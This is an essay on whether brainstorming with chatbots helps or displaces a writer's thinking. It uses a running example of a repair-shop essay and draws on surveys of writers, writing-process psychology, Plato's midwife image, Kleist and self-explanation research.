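# Brainstorming with conversational AI: whether it sharpens a writer's thinking or replaces it

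## What brainstorming with a chatbot involves

Brainstorming with a chatbot means working out ideas for a piece of writing in conversation with a program such as ChatGPT or Claude, by typing or speaking. Writers often do it before they draft, though some do it halfway through or afterwards. The word "brainstorming" comes from meetings in which a group tries to produce many ideas for later use. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised the method, divided it into stages in which people have ideas, group them, and then decide among them. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, mention two old problems with such meetings: people have to wait their turn to speak, and they hold ideas back for fear of what the others will think. A writer alone with a chatbot has no colleagues to wait for or worry about, which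 is probably part of the attraction.

In writing, ideation means finding and choosing ideas before and during drafting. Choosing ideas matters as much as finding them, and a chatbot can take over either task.

### One idea, three conversations

Suppose a writer wants to write an essay about a repair shop in her town. The owner fixes radios, clocks and lamps, and one wall holds repaired things that nobody collected. The writer feels sure the wall is worth writing about but doesn't yet know what the essay would claim, so she opens a chat with a chatbot.

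She could describe the shop to the chatbot and ask for ten angles. Within seconds she has throwaway culture, the right to repair, the loneliness of skilled work, the price of labour compared with the price of a new radio, objects as stores of memory, and five more. She crosses out eight, hesitates over memory, and settles on the idea that people pay for a repair to stop feeling guilty about the broken thing. In this use, called suggestion, the chatbot offers ideas for the writer to accept, change or reject.

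Or she could tell the chatbot to ask her one question at a time and to offer no ideas. It asks which object on the wall she remembers best. She types that it was a green kitchen radio with her old chemistry teacher's name on the tag. It asks why she thinks he never collected it. She writes three sentences, deletes them, and guesses that he only wanted to know that somebody could still fix it. She could base an essay on that guess, which she wrote herself, though a question prompted it. This is elicitation, in which the chatbot asks questions and the writer supplies the ideas. The two uses can overlap, because a question such as "Could guilt have something to do with it?" also suggests an idea.

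Or she could ramble into her phone for six minutes on the walk home, about the wall, the owner's hands, the smell of solder, and her father's watch, which she left at a jeweller's years ago and never fetched. The chatbot sorts this into a five-point summary. If the summary leads with consumer waste and omits the watch, it leaves out what may well be the essay's subject, and she will notice only if she remembers mentioning it. So a summary can look like pure elicitation, because every idea in it began with her, even though the chatbot has done half of the ideation.

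### Terms for what goes on

Psychologists distinguish divergent thinking, which produces many different ideas, from convergent thinking, which narrows them to one. When the writer asks for ten angles, the chatbot produces the ideas and she narrows them down. When she rambles aloud, the roles are nearly reversed. When she answers questions, she has to do both herself, which is slower.

Fixation is difficulty moving away from an idea after seeing it. If "throwaway culture" was at the top of the list, every opening she tries afterwards may drift towards the subject of landfill. A newspaper headline could have the same effect, but the chatbot's suggestion comes just when she is looking for an idea, and in answer to her own description of the shop.

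Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. She offloads when she lets the model select which of her six minutes mattered. Offloading is generally fine, as with a shopping list, but it becomes a worry when the person needed to do the work themselves. TEXT (2026), a research centre at Aarhus University in Denmark, found that this was the main concern about AI among the high-school students it surveyed. One student wrote, "I feel a little dumber every time I use it."

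Originality is how far one idea or text departs from what is usual for the task. Throwaway culture scores low, because most people who saw that wall would think of it. The teacher who only wanted to know that somebody could still fix his radio scores higher. Collective diversity is how much the ideas or texts of different people differ from one another. Suppose forty writers describe the same wall to the same model and half of them end up writing about guilt. Each essay might be more original than one its author would have written alone, but the forty essays would be more alike than if everyone had worked without the model. Doshi and Hauser (2024) examined this possibility in an early experiment in which some of the writers could get story ideas from GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time.

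Perceived ownership is how strongly a writer feels that an idea or text is their own. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Our writer would readily call the chemistry teacher their own idea, but might hesitate to say the same of guilt.

People's sense of ownership may differ from what an onlooker would conclude. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, published interviews with 125 creative professionals, almost half of them writers. All of them wanted to stay in control of their work, but one artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026), in *Who's driving?*, then asked nine working artists, writers and designers to estimate AI's share of the ideation from 120 of these interviews. The judges did not see the passages in which the interviewees described who was in charge. Their average estimate was 32 out of 100, with a very wide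 spread. This figure is rough because the judges never saw the works and each field had only one judge. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the claims of full control that were common in the interviews. Vintar and colleagues suspect self-deception, but call their evidence for it weak.

### When the conversation takes place

The same chat does different work depending on what the writer has already put on paper.

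If she opens the chatbot before writing anything, she reads its first reply while her idea is barely formed, which is when she is most likely to fixate on what it suggests. If she has first filled a page with private notes, she can compare the ten angles with them and see that memory was already there and guilt is new. After a draft, she can use the conversation to test claims she has committed to. She can ask where the argument is weakest, or what a stranger would take the essay to be about. She may still need new ideas at that point, because a good objection could send her back to the wall of radios to start again.

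Govers and colleagues have some evidence on timing, though it comes from teams rather than lone writers. In ten workshops, 54 people brainstormed the possible benefits and harms of AI products. They used the AI less when first coming up with ideas and more when grouping ideas and making decisions, and they preferred to start the exchange themselves. Govers and colleagues recommend that an AI give hints rather than solutions early on, and that it step in unasked only when a group is fixated or has run out of ideas. The AI improved the results when the subject was a chatbot companion but did little for them when the subject was the allocation of donor kidneys, which calls for expertise. A lone writer has no teammates to offer ideas, so she may want the AI's help earlier, though she may also be more easily led by it.

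### How the reply comes about

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses everything in the conversation so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training, first on an enormous body of text and then on examples and ratings that push the model towards replies people find useful. Many current models also generate working text before the reply. The model can draw only on its training, the conversation, and any notes or documents the program supplies. It cannot bring up her father's watch if the writer has never mentioned it. Given only two lines about a repair shop, it will tend towards what people commonly write about repair shops.

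OpenAI's *Using voice*, a guide to ChatGPT, distinguishes live voice conversation from dictation, which turns speech into prompt text before the user sends it. With dictation, our writer can ramble without interruption, then read and correct the transcript before the chatbot replies. In a live conversation, the model answers aloud and can ask follow-up questions, so it may respond at her first long pause and influence what she says next. Because of this difference, a finding about one mode may not hold for the other.

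### How many writers do it

The most useful figures on professionals come from *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025), a survey of 1,190 writing professionals for Gotham Ghostwriters, an American ghostwriting agency. Respondents included marketers, journalists, ghostwriters and editors, and 61% used AI at least sometimes. Among those users, 68% (about four in ten of all respondents) brainstormed with it, described in the questionnaire as engaging "with AI in dialogue to generate ideas".

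Drafting is a separate item and nearly as common as brainstorming. 63% of the users had AI generate text that they then edited, while only 7% published AI text without significant editing. Since 68% brainstormed with AI, at least 31% must have used it for both brainstorming and drafting. 51% had AI look for flaws and inconsistencies in text they had already written.

Combining Bernoff's figures for AI use and for brainstorming suggests that more than half of content marketers brainstorm with AI, compared with about a quarter of journalists. Writers' associations and newsletters passed the survey around, so it is not a random sample, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Bernoff's definition of brainstorming also covers both asking a chatbot for ten angles and having it ask the writer one question at a time, so the figures don't show how many writers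 practise suggestion and how many elicitation. Much of the argument about brainstorming with AI depends on that difference.

Novelists are more divided. Bernoff analyzed 291 fiction authors separately and found that 42% used AI. Brainstorming was their most common task, reported by 82% of the users, or about a third of all the fiction authors. In Britain, Collett (2025) surveyed 258 published novelists for *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* and found that 67% never used AI. The rest used it mostly for what they considered "non-creative" tasks. About 20% of the novelists looked up facts with it and about 8% edited with it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Nine in ten of Collett's novelists publish through traditional houses, which may explain some of the difference from Bernoff's group.

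In late 2025, TEXT surveyed 155 communication professionals and 364 high-school students in Denmark about how they use AI. Brainstorming ranked just behind research in both groups. TEXT counted writing first drafts as a separate use, which 49% of the professionals and 32% of the students reported.

The practice is less common among the general public. YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025) surveyed 1,147 adult US citizens in August 2025, and 60% said they never used AI to help them write. Of those who did, half used it to generate ideas and 35% to write parts of documents or messages. A differently worded poll, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), found in April 2026 that 29% of Americans had used AI to generate creative ideas and 24% to draft or proofread.

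All of these figures probably understate current use. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that 51% of Americans never write with AI, down from the earlier 60%, and 17% do so at least weekly, up from 12%. Results from a second round of the survey of professionals, Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), are due in early 2027.

### What the disagreement is about

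Most of the argument has two sides, but some people hold both views. *AI as 'Tool for thought'*, an essay from the communication school USC Annenberg, begins with the worry that people who let a machine write for them will lose the thinking they do while writing, and ends with the hope that a model that asks good questions could make them think harder.

One side holds that talking with a chatbot draws out thoughts the writer already had but couldn't reach alone. The other holds that writers think by writing, so the conversation either skips that thinking or replaces it with the chatbot's ideas.

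The answer depends on whether speech can serve the same purpose as writing, whose ideas end up in the text, and what happens to originality when many writers consult the same few models. It also depends on what a writer can still do without the chatbot, and on whether a chatbot would ever tell the woman with the repair shop that her idea isn't good enough yet.

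## The view that thinking happens in the writing

Writers who distrust brainstorming with a chatbot often sum up their reasons in a slogan, "writing is thinking". Taken literally it can't be right. People think in the bath, and they turn out plenty of prose without thinking at all. The argument behind the slogan is more careful, and it goes roughly like this:

1. An idea is vaguer than it feels until its owner has put it into sentences.
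2. Making the sentences exposes gaps and forces the parts of the idea into an order.
3. The sentences stay on the page, where the writer can inspect and change them.
4. Therefore a writer who skips the composing skips part of the thinking.

Most of this argument is older than chatbots. Graham (2022), a programmer, investor and essayist, published one of the clearest versions, *Putting Ideas into Words*, nine months before ChatGPT came out.

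### From a hunch to a page

Graham observes that people who write about a subject they know well often find that they knew it less well than they thought. Their first words are wrong, and once they have fixed them they notice that the idea was incomplete too. He estimates that half the ideas in a finished essay come to the writer while writing it. People who never write their ideas down don't discover these gaps, because an idea can feel complete to the person who has it. He compares them to the film character who, when pressed about his plan, taps his head and says "It's all up here," which tells the audience that the plan isn't fully worked out.

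The woman with the repair shop is in a similar position when she feels sure that the wall of uncollected radios means something. O'Sullivan, in *Writing is thinking*, calls this a "felt sense", a term the writing researcher Sondra Perl developed from the work of a psychotherapist, and adds that a hunch "is compatible with thousands of articulations". People may abandon repaired things out of guilt, or they may only have wanted to know that somebody could still do the job. Both explanations fit her feeling, but each would make a different essay. O'Sullivan thinks she finds out by writing which version she can defend and which combined two separate ideas. If a model writes the passage, she gets one of the thousands of possible versions and can't tell whether she would have arrived at it herself.

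Grammar prompts some of the thinking. To turn a feeling about a wall of radios into a sentence, the writer has to supply a subject and a verb. Even Fourie, who criticizes the slogan that writing is thinking in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, observes that a sentence makes its author choose agents and causes, and that planning one may reveal a missing causal link. Because prose is sequential, the writer also has to decide whether her father's watch comes before or after the chemistry teacher, and the decision may show her that the essay is about her father.

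Once a writer has a draft, she can read it as a stranger would, which Graham considers the real test. The stranger has only the words, so she has to add what she left out or qualify what she wrote. Graham often spends two weeks on an essay and rereads drafts fifty times, which he says would look like a mental disorder in conversation. Res Obscura's *What is happening to writing?* (2026), an essay by a historian, adds that writers work alone but have their work "tested against a reading public". Dron (2023), in *On Being Written*, goes further and calls his writing "an active participant in my cognition".

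Other defenders emphasize effort. A chatbot that makes writing easier takes away "the exploration that leads to new language and new questions", according to the summary of an essay by the novelist Alexandra Kleeman, Poets & Writers' *Touching Grass in the Age of AI* (2026). The summary ends, "A thorny process is in fact the point." But effort can't be the full explanation, because some of it teaches the writer nothing. O'Sullivan, for example, is happy to let a model reformat references.

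Graham draws a much stronger conclusion than these observations support. He argues that since writing always makes ideas more precise and more complete, people who have never written about a subject can't have "fully formed ideas" about it. This follows only if "fully formed" means that no further writing could improve the idea. By that standard, even the ideas he has reread 50 times aren't fully formed, because another reading might improve them. He also accepts that chess players, and to some extent mathematicians, can work things out in their heads, and that architects presumably learn most by putting up buildings. He even counts composing a paragraph in his head on a walk as writing. So he seems to care about composing the words, with the page as an aid.

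In *Writes and Write-Nots*, Graham (2024) drops the exceptions he had made two years earlier. He claims that there is "a kind of thinking that can only be done by writing" and quotes the computer scientist Leslie Lamport: "If you're thinking without writing, you only think you're thinking." He predicts that in a couple of decades AI will have left few people able to write, and that the world will divide into "thinks and think-nots". The prediction depends on the stronger claim, but his argument for that claim is in the earlier essay, where he sensibly qualified it.

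### How writing produces ideas

Testimony from professional writers is weak evidence about everyone else, because they may be people who think best by writing. Psychologists have tried to describe in more general terms how writing shapes thinking.

The model that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in the early 1980s divides composing into three processes. In planning, the writer generates ideas, organises them and sets goals. In translating, she turns ideas into text, and in reviewing, she reads and edits it. She can move between these processes at any time. Halfway through a sentence, she can spot a problem, go back to planning and change the purpose of the whole piece. Baaijen and Galbraith explain in *Discovery Through Writing* (2018) that Flower and Hayes attribute discovery to the problems of writing for a reader. To make someone else see her point, the writer has to solve a problem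 she wouldn't have met if she had kept the idea to herself, and solving it may change how she sees the point.

Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia added a distinction between knowledge telling and knowledge transforming, which explains why some writing teaches the writer nothing. In knowledge telling, which is how novices mostly write, the writer sets down what she already knows, more or less in the order it comes to mind. In knowledge transforming, she checks each idea against the text's purpose and may drop, move or rethink it, so her understanding changes along with the text. On this account, a student can fill four pages without having a new thought, and the claim that thinking happens in the writing is true only of some writing by some people.

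In both models, the ideas are already in memory and the writer has to retrieve them. David Galbraith, who studies the psychology of writing, thinks that much of what a writer knows isn't stored as ideas. Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, illustrate this with a small neural network designed by the psychologists McClelland and Rogers. Given "canary" and "can", it produces "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The network computes these answers each time from the strengths of the connections between its units, and no unit stores the statement that a canary can sing.

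Galbraith treats a writer's knowledge of a subject in the same way. It consists of connection strengths that her whole past experience has left behind, which he calls her disposition towards the topic. To get at it she has to produce something:

1. The topic activates a great many units at once, and activation passes between them until it settles into a pattern that fits the connections as well as possible.
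2. The writer puts what she can of this pattern into a burst of words. One utterance can't hold all of it, so the words are only a partial fit.
3. The words feed back and damp down the units behind them. The next time round, activation settles into a different pattern, drawn from what the first burst left out.
4. She writes another burst, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a writer types, "People don't come back for the things they've had repaired." She might then write, "They wanted it mended more than they wanted it." She got the second thought from the first sentence rather than from memory, and she might never have had it if she had started with a different sentence. Galbraith calls this process knowledge constituting.

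In his full theory, it works alongside the deliberate rearranging that Bereiter and Scardamalia described. Rearranging makes ideas coherent but adds none, so a writer discovers most when she does both. But the two interfere with each other. While she follows a thought from burst to burst, she can't also arrange it for a reader, and when she carries out a plan, the plan determines what she writes next.

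Galbraith's theory long predates chatbots, but it suggests how brainstorming with one could do harm. When a chatbot gives a writer ten ready-made angles, they enter her memory as explicit ideas. If she then writes about one of them, she is retrieving the chatbot's idea and translating it into prose, which is knowledge telling.

### What writers know before and after

Galbraith's experiments compare what people know, or feel they know, before and after they write. In some early ones, students either made notes for an essay or wrote full text. High self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour to their company, came up with more new ideas when they made notes. Low self-monitors, who behave much the same whoever is there, came up with more when they wrote full text. According to Baaijen, Galbraith and De Glopper (2010), in *Writing*, only the new ideas from full text were associated with a feeling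 of understanding the subject better.

Baaijen and colleagues then ran a more detailed study with 84 students at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. Each student spent ten minutes listing ideas about whether our growing dependence on computers and the internet is a good development, and rated how much they knew about the topic from 1 to 7. Half of them then spent five minutes on an outline, while the others wrote one sentence summing up their opinion. Everyone had thirty minutes to write an article for the university newspaper while software recorded their keystrokes. Afterwards the students rated their knowledge again, made a new list of ideas, and marked how closely each one matched an idea on the first list.

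Students who started from one sentence felt they knew more after writing, while those who started from an outline showed no detectable change. The type of plan had a small effect, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the final ratings.

In their lists of ideas, outliners produced about as many new ideas as the others. Among the one-sentence planners, the students whose rating stayed the same had the most new ideas, nearly eight on average, against about five for those whose rating rose. So a writer can feel that she understands more without having had more new ideas than another writer. The theory allows for this, since it holds that new ideas have two sources and only one brings understanding. But earlier studies had found that understanding and new ideas rose together, and Baaijen and colleagues had to explain the difference after the fact.

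Baaijen and Galbraith later analysed the keystrokes in more detail, evidently from the same experiment. Students who reorganised their text more as they wrote tended to gain more, though the correlation was weak (0.24). Among the one-sentence planners, those who wrote sentences loosely, with short pauses and many changes along the way, also tended to gain more. Outliners who wrote this way tended to feel they knew less afterwards than before.

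Two experienced writing tutors graded the articles. On the whole, students who felt they had learned more did not write better articles. A teacher who assigns an essay to make students think, but grades it on how well it reads, may be rewarding the wrong students. To get round this, Baaijen and Galbraith suggest that writers start with an overall aim but no outline, draft freely, and look for the structure afterwards. This won't suit everyone. In a companion paper on the same students, Baaijen, Galbraith and de Glopper found that the value of an outline also depended on the writer's beliefs about writing.

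These results support the idea that how people write affects what they get out of it. But every student wrote, so the results can't show that writing for half an hour is better than talking the question over or just thinking about it. The measure of understanding is also a single question about how much people feel they know, and Graham argues that such feelings are unreliable.

The experiment also fits poorly with the view that thinking happens in the writing, since the outliners composed for thirty minutes and on average felt no wiser. Holdinga (2021) fits it even less well. In history tasks, planning affected the quality of the text but not the quality of the thinking, and Holdinga concludes that historical thinking and writing appear to be separate processes. The study covers only one subject and concerns planning more than drafting, but it should discourage anyone from judging the quality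 of a person's thought by their prose.

### How far the argument reaches into brainstorming

Two people can accept all of this and still disagree about whether the woman with the repair shop should open a chatbot.

In *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*, Warner (2026), a former writing teacher who wrote the book *More Than Words*, objects to using ChatGPT for a first draft or as a brainstorming partner. He holds that people who do so are "changing writing into not writing, but something else". He also objects to consulting a chatbot after the draft is written. When Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described having a chatbot play different readers of his work, Warner answered that writers should keep developing a sense of audience for themselves.

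Bakker (2026), a software developer who uses AI all day, makes a narrower complaint in *Don't use AI to write*. He won't let AI write documents, because a person who generates one from a few bullet points is "skipping the thinking step". He welcomes its help with sorting data and finding patterns before he writes. Once he has a draft, he asks the chatbot for questions about it, or for what the main point seems to be, and works out the answers himself. He advises against asking it for fixes. He adds that AI tools are bad at coming up with new ideas, but his argument doesn't depend on this, because a writer who was given brilliant ideas would still have skipped the thinking.

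So there is a strong claim, that any chat before drafting displaces thought, and a weak one, that only handing over the prose does.

The strong claim is plausible for suggestion, where the writer reads ten angles before she has written a sentence of her own, but much harder to defend for elicitation. When the chatbot asks why the chemistry teacher never collected his radio, she types three sentences, deletes them and tries again, which is composing. Galbraith and Baaijen explain that in Hayes's revised model of 2012, even a written plan draws on the same four processes as full text: proposing an idea, putting it into words, transcribing the words and evaluating the result. Typing an answer to a chatbot must draw on them too. Graham himself says in a footnote that a conversation can take place in writing, and that at the limit, as in Seneca's letters, it becomes essay writing.

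In schools, students who keep learning journals answer prompts about their own learning in writing, and nobody expects polished text. Baaijen and Galbraith consider the practice consistent with their findings because it gives students a reason to put their understanding into words without worrying about a reader. A chatbot that asks one question at a time and offers no ideas is fairly similar to a learning journal.

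A question might displace the writer's next thought. In Galbraith's theory, each burst responds to the one before, and a question from outside shifts the topic, even if only a little. *Expert writing, ChatGPT-like tools and originality*, a blog essay, raises a similar concern about interruptions of every kind. It separates the writing that experts do to think from the writing they do for readers, a distinction from a lecture by the writing teacher Larry McEnerney. While a writer alternates between writing and thinking, any intervention can break up a thought that is still forming, so the blogger keeps the text editor's AI assistant off during that phase. Stopping on purpose to look something up is fine. By the same reasoning, a writer would do better to turn to a chatbot when she has run out of things to say than to let it answer after every line.

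The weak claim also has a flaw. Bakker lets AI find patterns in his material before he writes, but finding the pattern is often the thinking. The chatbot that reduced six minutes of rambling to five points, and left out the watch, may have determined what the essay would be about even though it wrote none of the essay's prose.

O'Sullivan suggests a better place to draw the line in his reply to the objection that people have always thought with tools. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man, Otto, who consults a notebook so reliably that it becomes part of his mind, and the same might be said of a chatbot. O'Sullivan answers that Otto's notebook holds what Otto has already worked through, whereas a language model does the working through. He applies the same distinction to dictation, since Milton and Henry James spoke their books aloud but formed the sentences themselves.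 He is writing about generated prose, but his test also applies to brainstorming. A transcript of the writer's own answers is like Otto's notebook, but a chatbot's list of ten angles is not, because the writer didn't work them out.

### Writing as one aid among several

Fourie, an economic historian, accepts most of the observations but rejects the slogan. He argues that writing can contribute to thinking without being identical to it, so the question is which part of writing an author hands over to AI. He distinguishes seven tasks.

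| Task | What it involves | Fourie's view of it |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Transcription | Putting settled content into grammatical form | An author can often delegate it |
| Externalisation | Making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect | Learning and discovery depend on it |
| Generating candidates | Producing alternative claims, structures and examples | Help is useful if the author has criteria for comparing them |
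| Revision and criticism | Finding faults and changing the account | People and AI may work well together |
| Selection and verification | Deciding what is supported and important | The author remains accountable |
| Narrative design | Choosing causes, emphasis and order | It belongs to judgment, because it changes what readers believe |
| Deliberate practice | Building the ability to do all of these | Today's manuscript can't show its value |

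A writer who asks for ten angles hands over the generating of candidates, and Fourie has a simple formula for why that could pay. Suppose an author has *B* hours for an argument, and each version takes *v* hours to produce and *s* hours to check. The number of versions she can examine is

*n* = *B* / (*v* + *s*)

A writer who needs seven hours to produce a version and one to check it can examine five versions in forty hours. If a model cuts the seven hours to one, she can examine twenty. Even if production took no time, she could examine only forty, because each version would still take an hour to check.

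Fourie expects the largest immediate gains to go to researchers who write in a second language. He gives the example of a researcher who needs three hours to write a page that takes a native speaker one hour. Much of her difficulty is with English, so the extra time doesn't mean she is thinking three times as hard about her evidence.

The formula treats producing a version and judging it as separate jobs, and Fourie concedes that they may not be. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in 1985 that scholars discover the details of an argument only by writing it out, and often find a flaw in its foundations as they do. If she is right, writers may judge twenty generated versions less well than five of their own. Many children of immigrants understand a language they can't speak, and choosing from a list of angles is more like understanding than speaking. Fourie answers that how much composing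 and judging interact depends on the task. They hardly interact when someone describes a standard method. They interact most in an original argument from unsettled evidence, which is the kind of work people want to brainstorm about.

Fourie gives the example of a historian with an awkward document and two possible explanations, of which only the less familiar one accounts for it. If she asks a model for a draft before she has stated the problem in her own words, it will usually return a clear version of the familiar explanation. She will then be comparing her revisions with a finished text, and may never consider the other explanation. Fourie therefore recommends that authors write their own account before using the model. He acknowledges that nobody has tested on scholars whether seeing an early draft makes them more likely to adopt its framing.

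Some people do their thinking before they write. Newport's *In Defense of Thinking* quotes Hemingway describing his habits as "long periods of thinking, short periods of writing". If Graham replied that Hemingway must have been composing sentences in his head, as Graham does on walks, he would be counting any thinking in words as writing. The claim that thinking happens in the writing would then be true by definition, and it wouldn't help anyone decide what to do about chatbots.

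### Which premises hold up

These critics give little reason to doubt that ideas feel more finished than they are, or that writing them down exposes the gaps. The evidence is mostly testimony, but it comes from both sides of the argument. The Groningen results suggest one condition, which is that the writer must leave some of the direction open while writing. A draft can also be reread and inspected, but so can a chatbot transcript, so this is no argument against chatbots.

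The conclusion does not follow for brainstorming. A writer who chats for ten minutes and then drafts for three hours still does the composing that she would skip if the chatbot wrote her essay. If writing sentences exposes gaps in an idea, it should do so for a borrowed idea too. To show that she has lost something, Warner would also have to show that starting from the chatbot's idea turns the later drafting into knowledge telling.

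Galbraith's theory gives a reason to expect that, and the outliners' flat ratings are consistent with it. But the outliners wrote their own outlines, so the harm may come from having a detailed plan, whoever made it. If so, a chat that leaves the writer with one sentence she wants to defend should do less harm than a chat that leaves her with a five-point structure, even if all five points were hers. No experiment described here has compared the two.

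Many writers who brainstorm with AI don't write the draft themselves afterwards, and Bernoff's survey found a good deal of overlap between professionals who brainstorm with AI and those who draft with it. When writers use AI for both steps on the same piece, the argument that thinking happens in the writing applies to them without any extra premise.

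## The view that talking draws out a writer's own thoughts

Writers who like brainstorming with a chatbot can accept their critics' first premise, that an idea is vaguer than it feels until its owner puts it into words, but they add that the words can come in conversation. They think the woman with the repair shop already half knows why the wall of radios matters to her, and that talking to a patient listener will help her say it sooner than starting from a blank page would. This view is much older than computers, and in its classic statements the listener doesn't need to have any ideas.

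### The midwife

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates asks Theaetetus, a gifted young mathematician, what knowledge is. Theaetetus has tried the question before without finding an answer that satisfies him, and he can't stop worrying about it. Socrates tells him that these are labour pains. He says that he practises his mother's trade, midwifery, on minds instead of bodies, and that he is barren, like the midwives of Athens, who were past childbearing. He says he asks questions because he has no wisdom of his own to give, and that his companions have never learned anything from him, but have "found in themselves many fair things".

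Socratic midwifery is an especially pure form of elicitation. Burnyeat (2012), in *Socratic midwifery, Platonic inspiration*, explains that Plato contrasts it with the teaching of the sophists, who treated a pupil as an empty vessel to be filled with their own ideas. The ideas that Socrates draws out are rooted in the pupil's experience.

Plato also limits the method. Socrates says that some people have no ideas for him to draw out, and he sends them to study with a sophist. A student who has to write about monetary policy but has no view of it may be in the same position, and asking her what she really thinks won't help. Drawing out an idea also doesn't show that it is any good. Socrates says the greatest part of his art is testing whether the idea is sound, and every definition Theaetetus offers fails the test. Burnyeat thinks Theaetetus still gains something, because he has found out what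 he believed and that he didn't know what he thought he knew.

Socrates also contributes more ideas than his claim to be barren suggests. When Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is perception, Socrates spends pages connecting the suggestion with the doctrines of Protagoras and Heraclitus, until the young man can't tell whether he agrees with the result. Socrates replies that he is only offering "tastes from each of the wise" to help bring Theaetetus's own opinion to light. Burnyeat takes this seriously, since people don't fully know their opinion until they have seen what follows from it and whether they can still accept it. But a sceptic could fairly say that by then much of the opinion is Protagoras's. The midwife comparison fits a chatbot even less well, because a chatbot can produce endless ideas on any subject and leaves them out only if the writer tells it to.

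### The sister

In his essay *On the Gradual Construction of Thoughts During Speech*, the German playwright Heinrich von Kleist advises a friend who can't work something out by thinking to tell it to the first acquaintance he meets. Kleist thought the listener needn't be clever or even ask questions. The essay dates from 1805, but according to a French edition, *L'Élaboration de la pensée par le discours* (2023), it first appeared in 1878, long after his death.

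He uses himself as the example. When he is stuck on a legal dispute or an algebra problem, he mentions it to his sister, who is working behind him, and discovers what hours of brooding might not have shown him. She knows neither law nor mathematics. He admits that her questions sometimes lead him to the point, but he doesn't think they explain the effect.

He explains that he always starts with some obscure notion distantly connected with what he is looking for. He begins a sentence without knowing how it will end, and his mind, "obliged to find an end", turns the notion into a clear thought as he speaks. To gain time he mumbles, drags out his conjunctions and adds phrases he doesn't need. If his sister moves as though to interrupt, he thinks harder. Speech of this kind, he writes, is like a second wheel turning on the same axle as thought. Speaking helps in this way only while the thought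 is unfinished, and someone who has thought everything through beforehand gets only relief from saying it.

Kleist's account closely resembles Galbraith's, in which thoughts emerge in bursts of words. Kleist even writes that "it is not we who know" but a certain state of mind of ours. So Galbraith's theory counts against starting from a chatbot's list of angles, but much less against talking.

### Explaining aloud

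Psychologists who study learning offer better evidence than the anecdote about a sister or the metaphor about midwives. They have found that people who explain material to themselves as they study learn more from it, which they call the self-explanation effect. Michelene Chi and her colleagues first saw it in 1989 in eight college students studying worked examples in physics. The four who later solved more problems gave about fifteen explanations per example, while the other four gave about three. But good students may simply explain more, so the next step was to make people explain and see whether they learned more.

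Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, recruited 24 eighth-graders who had never taken a biology course. They tested what the pupils knew about blood circulation, then gave them a textbook passage of 101 sentences, each on its own sheet of paper. Fourteen pupils had to say what each sentence meant. The experimenter mostly just reminded them to do this, but asked "What do you mean?" when an answer was vague, or "Flowing through what?" when a pupil said blood was flowing through "there". At 22 points the experimenter also asked what some part of the system was for. The other ten pupils read the passage twice, without prompts. Everyone then took a second test.

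One girl read that the septum divides the heart in two and that each side pumps blood to a different place. She said it was like a wall, "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". She worked this out herself by combining two sentences from the passage with what she knew about walls. At least 30% of the pupils' explanations drew on everyday or background knowledge in this way.

The pupils prompted to explain the textbook aloud improved by 32 percentage points on average, and the unprompted pupils by 22. Eight of the fourteen prompted pupils finished with a fully correct understanding of the circulation, compared with two of the nine unprompted pupils who had started without one. About a quarter of the explanations were wrong, but the errors didn't seem to hinder anyone's learning. Chi and colleagues suspect that once pupils have said a wrong explanation aloud, they correct it when a later sentence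 in the textbook contradicts it.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Chi and colleagues had hoped that a second reading would even out the time, but the explainers still spent about twice as long on the passage (two hours and five minutes, against one hour and six). The questions about what each part was for also steered them towards what the harder test questions required. And a writer has no textbook, so if the woman talks herself into a false theory about why people abandon radios, there is no next sentence to correct her.

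In brainstorming too, a listener who contributes almost nothing can get people to make connections they might not otherwise have made. After a few prompts, many of the pupils carried on explaining without any. Chi and colleagues also cite a review by the education researcher Noreen Webb of 19 studies of small groups learning mathematics and computing. Pupils who gave elaborate explanations tended to do well, whereas receiving them had little connection with achievement. This isn't proof, since strong pupils probably do more of the explaining, but it favours a chatbot that makes the writer explain over one that explains things to her.

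### What a listener does

Talking to someone could help for several reasons, and a chatbot supplies some of them better than others.

One explanation is that people talk faster than they can edit themselves. In *I Started Talking to My Computer Instead of Typing* (2025), Katie Parrott, who writes for the technology newsletter Every, says that typing involves "micro-decisions about phrasing and punctuation and rhythm" that take her attention off her ideas. She had drafted seven articles by talking to an app that transcribes her words and passes them to ChatGPT. Every makes the app, so she isn't a neutral witness. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because she talks at 120 words a minute and can type as fast when she concentrates. It may also matter that speakers can't go back and change what they've said. When our writer typed three sentences about her chemistry teacher and deleted them,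 she could act as though she had never thought them. If she had said them aloud, she would have had to carry on from them, as Kleist did.

A listener also makes the speaker fill in what she has left implicit. Alone, she can get by with "that thing about the radios", but someone who has never seen the shop needs to know which radios and what about them. A chatbot that knows nothing of the shop needs the same details, up to a point, but language models are very good at guessing what a fragment means, and after a good guess the writer doesn't have to explain. Kleist's translators disagree about how such quick understanding affects a speaker. In Michael Hamburger's version, a glance showing that the listener has grasped a half-expressed thought often saves us the trouble of expressing the rest. In Pastelegram's *On the Gradual Construction of Thoughts While Speaking*, the same glance helps us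 find the words for the other half. Both surely happen in conversation, but a chatbot that completes the writer's thought has the first effect, because she no longer has to express the rest herself.

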